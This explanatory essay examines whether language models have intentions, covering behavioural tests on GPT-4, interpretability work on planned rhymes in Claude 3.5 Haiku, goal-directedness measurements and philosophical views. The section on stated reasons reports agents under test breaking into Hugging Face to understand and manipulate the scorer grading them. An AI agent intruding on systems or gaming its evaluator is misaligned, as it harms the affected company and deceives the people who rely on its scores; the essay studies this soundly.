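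The test has to depend on what the agent believes. Ward and colleagues borrow an old example from philosophy, in which Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he did not intend to kill him by running over the pedestrian. The woman at her desk got up even though someone had secretly jammed the window. Applying Ward's test to her would mean showing her that the papers were already safe and seeing whether she still got up.

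The rat experiments changed how much the food was worth to the rat, whereas Ward's test keeps the value of the outcome the same and makes the action unnecessary for getting it. Either change should affect someone acting for the sake of the outcome, but not immediately affect someone acting from habit. The definition covers only the intention with which an agent acts now, which Ward and colleagues distinguish from an intention for the future, such as the man's plan for Saturday. A system could pass their test without keeping to any plan for long.

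### The banana game

Nobody can directly observe what a language model believes or values, so Ward and colleagues also define intention by behaviour. Roughly, a system intended an outcome if it acts differently when that outcome is already guaranteed. When researchers put the coin in CoinRun directly in front of the character, the ordinary network still ran to the end of the level, so by this definition it did not intend to get the coin.

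They then tried the method on OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023. In one demonstration, they instructed it to make the user say "banana" once. When a user asked what to have for breakfast, GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow fruit. Once the user had suggested a banana, it agreed and stopped hinting, but when the user suggested an apple, it kept hinting. By Ward's definition, it intended to get the user to say "banana" and did not intend to get them to say "apple".

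GPT-4 also chose means to a goal. In another version, the researchers told it that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". It wrote in its reasoning that it needed "monkey" first, then hinted at a fruit that monkeys like. Once the user had mentioned a monkey, it tried to get them to say "banana".

Another demonstration involved a goal that was not in the instructions. A user wrote that he thought he was having a heart attack and asked whether to chew some aspirin. GPT-4 told him to call for emergency help and not to treat himself. When the researchers added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin, provided he was not allergic. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4 intended to get him medical attention, an aim it would have acquired in training.

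The method can misidentify intentions. GPT-4 translated some French instructions for making an explosive when a user asked, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Applied mechanically, the definition implies that GPT-4 had translated the instructions so that the user would learn how to make the explosive. Ward and colleagues suggest other explanations. GPT-4 may not have connected the French text with the explosive until the user named it, much as Louis did not connect the pedestrian with his uncle. Or naming the explosive may have changed how GPT-4 balanced being helpful against avoiding harm. In Woodward's terms, the added sentence was a poor intervention because it could affect the reply by more than one route.

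Ward and colleagues also accept that their behavioural definition may apply to a very broad range of systems. Strictly, it requires a system to change its policy, but for GPT-4 they counted a reply with a different meaning as enough. By that looser standard, a thermostat intends the room to be warm, because it turns off the heater when someone lights a fire. They think that the better a system can be modelled as a rational agent, the more appropriate it is to ascribe intentions to it. The difference between GPT-4 and a thermostat is one of degree, but it is large, because GPT-4 adjusts to far more kinds of change.

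### A rabbit at the end of the line

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, looked for plans inside a model instead of inferring them from its replies. They examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, writes rhyming couplets. Given a first line about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it", the model wrote a second line comparing his hunger to a starving rabbit's.

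The researchers built a partial copy of the model out of 30 million "features", patterns of internal activity that they can often match to a concept. In the copy, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had produced any of the second line. The researchers had expected the model to generate a sensible line, with the rhyme selected only at the last word.

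They then changed these features in the original model. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote towards "habit" instead, and the words leading up to the rhyme changed. They also took a feature for "green" from another poem and added it at the line break. In the carrot couplet, adding the feature had an effect only at the line break.

Lindsey and colleagues went on to add the "rabbit" and "green" features in a random sample of 25 poems. The model ended its line with the chosen word in 70 per cent of cases. After a first line about moonlight, for example, it had originally written "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" added, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". So, in the notation used earlier:

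P(line ends in "green" | do(add "green" at the line break)) > P(line ends in "green")

This is a good case of a represented goal. Something in the model represents a word it has not yet produced, and changing that representation changes the line leading up to the word. The model also seems to work backwards, since the planned "rabbit" helped produce the comparison that introduces it. The user wanted a rhyme but did not specify the word "rabbit", so this smaller aim arose in the model, just as Leela's reason for moving a knight arose in the network.

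The evidence has limits. Lindsey and colleagues report finding features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated, either because their method missed some or because the model does not always plan. They estimate that the method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they describe their examples as success cases. Adding a feature from outside shows only that the model can follow such a signal, while suppressing the "rabbit" feature is better evidence that it was already following one.

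Other researchers have since asked how common this is. Ma and Rui, in *Where's the Plan?*, studied three families of open models in more than ten sizes. A probe could read the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break, and it did so better in larger models. But replacing those activations showed that only one model, Gemma-3-27B, depended on them. The others contained the information but did not seem to use it there. *What's the plan?* reports that pushing a model's internal activity in a chosen direction can change the rhyme, or the answer to a question, across many models. These results may be compatible, because a strong enough push could steer a model that does not normally use that signal.

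*(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* sets a stricter standard, counting a model as planning only if one internal state helps to cause both the planned word and the earlier words that prepare for it. Some models meet this standard in simple cases. For example, a feature for "accountant" makes a model write "an" instead of "a" before the noun. In rhyming couplets, the models often had a rhyme ready in advance, but even large ones seldom planned far ahead. The couplet about the rabbit therefore shows what one model can do, but other language models may not write this way.

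### Eight models and a tower of blocks

A planned rhyme lasts for one line. An agent at work on a longer task has to keep its aim through many steps, and it may fail either because it lacks the ability or because it does not use the ability it has. Everitt and colleagues tried to measure only the second kind of failure. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal:

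goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result at full ability − random result)

Suppose the task is to build the tallest possible tower from two of five blocks. Choosing at random gives an average height of 15 centimetres. If a model measures blocks well enough that it should average 17 centimetres, but it averages only 16, its score is (16 − 15)/(17 − 15), or 0.5. A less capable model that built towers as tall as its ability allowed would score 1, even if they were shorter than those of a more capable model that made less use of its ability.

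To estimate a model's full ability, the researchers tested each part of a task separately. For instance, they asked a model only to find the height of one block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated 10,000 attempts by an agent that made errors as large as the model's but otherwise chose the best tower. Each measurement was noisy, typically off by about a tenth of the block's height, and a model could take as many as it liked. In the spring of 2025, they ran eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic 30 times on each task, with three, four and five blocks.

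No model was fully goal-directed on the task of building the tallest tower or on a longer task that combined measuring, planning and building, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came so close that the researchers could not be sure they fell short. Every model took significantly fewer measurements of each block when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then went ahead without them.

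A long text can make a model perform worse. To check for this, the researchers led the Gemini models through the steps of a task one at a time in a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than when they managed the whole task themselves, so the length of the text can't fully explain their poorer performance. Encouragement helped only a little. Gemini 2.0 Flash built better towers when told to "really go for it" and worse ones when the instructions suggested that its answer did not matter, but even with encouragement it still fell short of its full ability.

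Persistence is one of the conditions for intention, and on this evidence these models had it to different degrees. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all the main tasks, and in a similar order when a tower of up to 15 blocks collapsed partway through and a model could either rebuild it or give up. Everitt and colleagues infer that goal-directedness is a fairly general property of a model. But all the tasks involved stacking blocks, and the researchers would like to see hundreds of tasks in many settings.

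A low score also doesn't show that a model has weak purposes. Everitt and colleagues tested only the goal in the instructions, and training may have given a model other goals, such as keeping its answers short or finishing promptly. Similarly, a man who intends to build a shelf may measure it only once before cutting because he is tired and wants to go to bed. A high score can also mislead. The weaker models sometimes got stuck repeating the same command to measure a block, which looks like diligence if one only counts the measurements. As with the overtrained rats, counting actions doesn't distinguish habits from actions done for a goal.

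*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines behavioural tests with probes of the model's activations. The researchers changed an agent's surroundings while keeping the task equally difficult, and the agent coped well. It also coped with tasks in which it had to reach one goal in order to reach another. But irrelevant things that resembled the goal affected its behaviour, which suggests that its goal-directedness was imperfect. The researchers used the probes to look for information about the goal both before and after the agent had written out its reasoning. As with the rhymes, the agent may not use all the information that a probe can find.

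In all these experiments, someone gave the model its task. A more lasting aim of the model's own would have to persist when its instructions were reworded and reappear in new conversations. GPT-4's insistence on emergency help may be such an aim, but a single pair of replies isn't enough to establish that.

### Do an agent's stated reasons name a cause?

Investigators have started to explain AI agents' actions by their motives, much as historians explain people's actions. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated an incident in which agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It reported that the attack seemed "primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer", the program that would grade the agents' work.

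Greenblatt, a member of the investigating team, explains in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the team took the agents' reasons for joining the attack from the reasoning they wrote as they worked. Such reasoning is not always a reliable guide to what a model is doing. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by estimating the rough size of the answer, working out the last digit separately, and combining the two. But when asked how it had got 95, the model described the method taught in schools, adding the ones and carrying the 1.

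Claude explained its sum afterwards, so the explanation could not have affected the answer. The agents, however, wrote their reasoning before they acted, and each later step took that reasoning as part of its input. The reasoning could therefore have helped cause their actions, even if it left out much of what was going on inside the model. A researcher could test this by editing the reasoning and letting the agent continue.

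The agents' behaviour also fits the explanation. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), they kept working together after finding the answers, and turned to understanding and manipulating the scoring system. This is close to Ward's test. If their only aim had been to get the answers, they should have stopped there, as GPT-4 stopped hinting once the user had said "banana". But nobody set this up as an experiment, and the agents gave different reasons for joining in.

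A direct test would change what the agents believed about the scorer. Greenblatt reports that they feared, mistakenly, that it would fail them if they had clearly obtained an answer by cheating. If that fear explains the attack, then:

P(agent joins | do(agent knows the scorer won't check)) < P(agent joins)

The investigators could not run such a test on the main model involved because they could not query it, according to a passage quoted in the online discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has called for inquiries into the "motives" behind incidents of this kind and how training and deployment produce them. Until someone makes the relevant changes and observes the result, the motive remains a reasonable hypothesis about the cause. It is roughly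 like a historian's account of why Napoleon invaded Russia, except that an experimenter could rerun the agents.

### Librarians, characters and living things

Even if further experiments gave the strongest possible evidence that these agents had motives, philosophers would still disagree about whether any of the agents *intended* anything, because they disagree about what an intention is.

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, start from the idea that a language model is like a library or a photocopier, which passes on what people have written but says nothing of its own. They largely defend this idea, since even a new sentence may inherit its meaning from the human writing it derives from. They think the idea has trouble explaining how a model can make up a name and use it to refer to something new, because nobody has used the name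 before. One solution is that the model has beliefs, desires and intentions. According to interpretationism, a system has these if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. The theory is related to Dennett's intentional stance and does not require the system to be conscious or even intelligent.

Interpretationism makes it relatively easy to have an intention, but it leaves open whether the intention is a cause. The chess program that brought its queen out early had no state that represented doing so. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* describes the stricter view of representationalists, on which having an attitude such as an intention involves an internal state that carries information, has content that can be true or false of the world, plays a certain role in the system and can have effects. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein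 and Levinstein (2026) consider both internal representations and dispositions to act. They examine several philosophical theories of representation, including ones based on causes and on selection, and argue that language models satisfy key conditions of each.

Dung and Thormann (2026) call people who think mental states play a key role in explaining what language models can do "inflationists". Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, is more cautious and has warned against using words like "believes" and "intends" too freely about language models. In a 2023 article in *Nature*, he and two colleagues proposed describing a chatbot as playing a role. On their view, the model produces what a certain character would be likely to write, and the character's goals are part of that role.

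Their best example is the game of twenty questions. A chatbot says it has thought of an object, and the user asks questions, then gives up. The chatbot names an object that fits all its answers. But if the user regenerates that reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits just as well. Someone who had really thought of an object at the start would name the same one every time. The chatbot only appeared to have made a commitment, and a commitment is the first thing Bratman's account requires.

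This is a good objection to taking a chatbot's announcements at face value, but it does not apply to every case. At the line break in the carrot couplet, Claude 3.5 Haiku had something like a commitment to a particular word, and altering that commitment changed the line. A chatbot that wrote its object down in a private note before the first question would also name the same object each time.

Another problem with the comparison to acting is that an actor who plays a thief has aims of his own, such as giving a good performance and getting paid. If the role-play view is right, a chatbot's character has no such person behind it, and the character's aims may be the only ones. Shanahan and his colleagues accept that a character's actions can do real harm, for example if it persuades a user to send it money. An actor who took wallets from the audience and kept them would find it hard to argue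 that he had not intended to steal, even if he had stayed in character throughout.

Other philosophers set requirements that no test of behaviour could show to be met. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that a text has literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind it, and that language models can't plausibly have the right kind. Lederman and Mahowald's argument runs in the opposite direction, so that if the model's new name really refers to something, that is a reason to think the model has intentions. On Hattiangadi and Schoubye's view, the model's inability to have the right intentions would be a reason to think the name refers to nothing. Anyone unsure whether language models have intentions will probably be equally unsure whether the name refers to anything, so neither argument is likely to persuade someone who starts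 on the other side.

Searle would add that manipulating symbols is not enough for a system to understand or want anything. Nicholson and Jaeger would point out that a language model does not maintain itself, so nothing is at stake for it. For these critics, more evidence of planning would be beside the point. The following table applies each view to the planned "rabbit":

| View | What would count as evidence of an intention | Is the planned "rabbit" enough? |
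|---|---|---|
| Interpretationism | Supposing that the system has the intention explains its behaviour well, including in new situations | Probably, if it explains the line better than improvising does, but the view doesn't require a look inside |
| Representationalism | A state stands for the outcome, and changing the state changes what the system does | Yes, for a very short-lived plan |
| Role play | A commitment that doesn't change when the same conversation is run again, and that belongs to more than a character | No, though it shows that a model can settle on a word in advance |
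| Consciousness required | Signs of experience, if anyone can agree on what they would be | No |
| Life required | The system keeps itself in existence, and its aims grow out of that | No |

Some of this disagreement is about words. A representationalist and someone who thinks only living things can have intentions could agree on how the model wrote the couplet, and that the planned word helped cause the line, but still disagree about whether to call it an intention. The role-play view, however, can be tested. If a model's aims belong only to a character, they should change when the character does, so researchers can give the same model different characters and see which aims remain.

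### Intention without consciousness or blame

The rat experiments suggest that a represented goal does not have to be conscious, and neither Bratman's conditions nor Ward's definition requires it to be. So evidence that a language model has intentions would not show that it feels anything. Evidence that it feels something would not show that it has intentions either, since a newborn baby in pain is presumably conscious but probably intends nothing. Someone who thinks that every real intention is conscious can still accept all the experiments, but will need another word for the state that Lindsey and colleagues altered.

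Intention and responsibility are also separate. A three-year-old who hides her brother's shoe may well intend to hide it, since she can choose how to do it and keep trying, but few people would hold her responsible as they would an adult. To be responsible, a person normally has to understand why an act is wrong and be able to act on that understanding. Bob is responsible for Alice's car although he did not intend to destroy it. Ashton's list covers such cases under indirect intent, which includes side effects that someone knows are almost certain. For example, a man who bombs a plane to collect the insurance on it can't excuse himself by saying he had nothing against the passengers, because he knew they would almost certainly die.

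An AI agent's intention to break into a company's computers would not necessarily make the agent blameworthy or excuse its developers. A person who sends a dog to fetch something from a neighbour's garden is responsible for the damage, even if the dog wanted to go. Developers choose the agent's training, tools and restrictions, and they may be negligent even if none of them intended the break-in and no one could have predicted the agent's particular plan.
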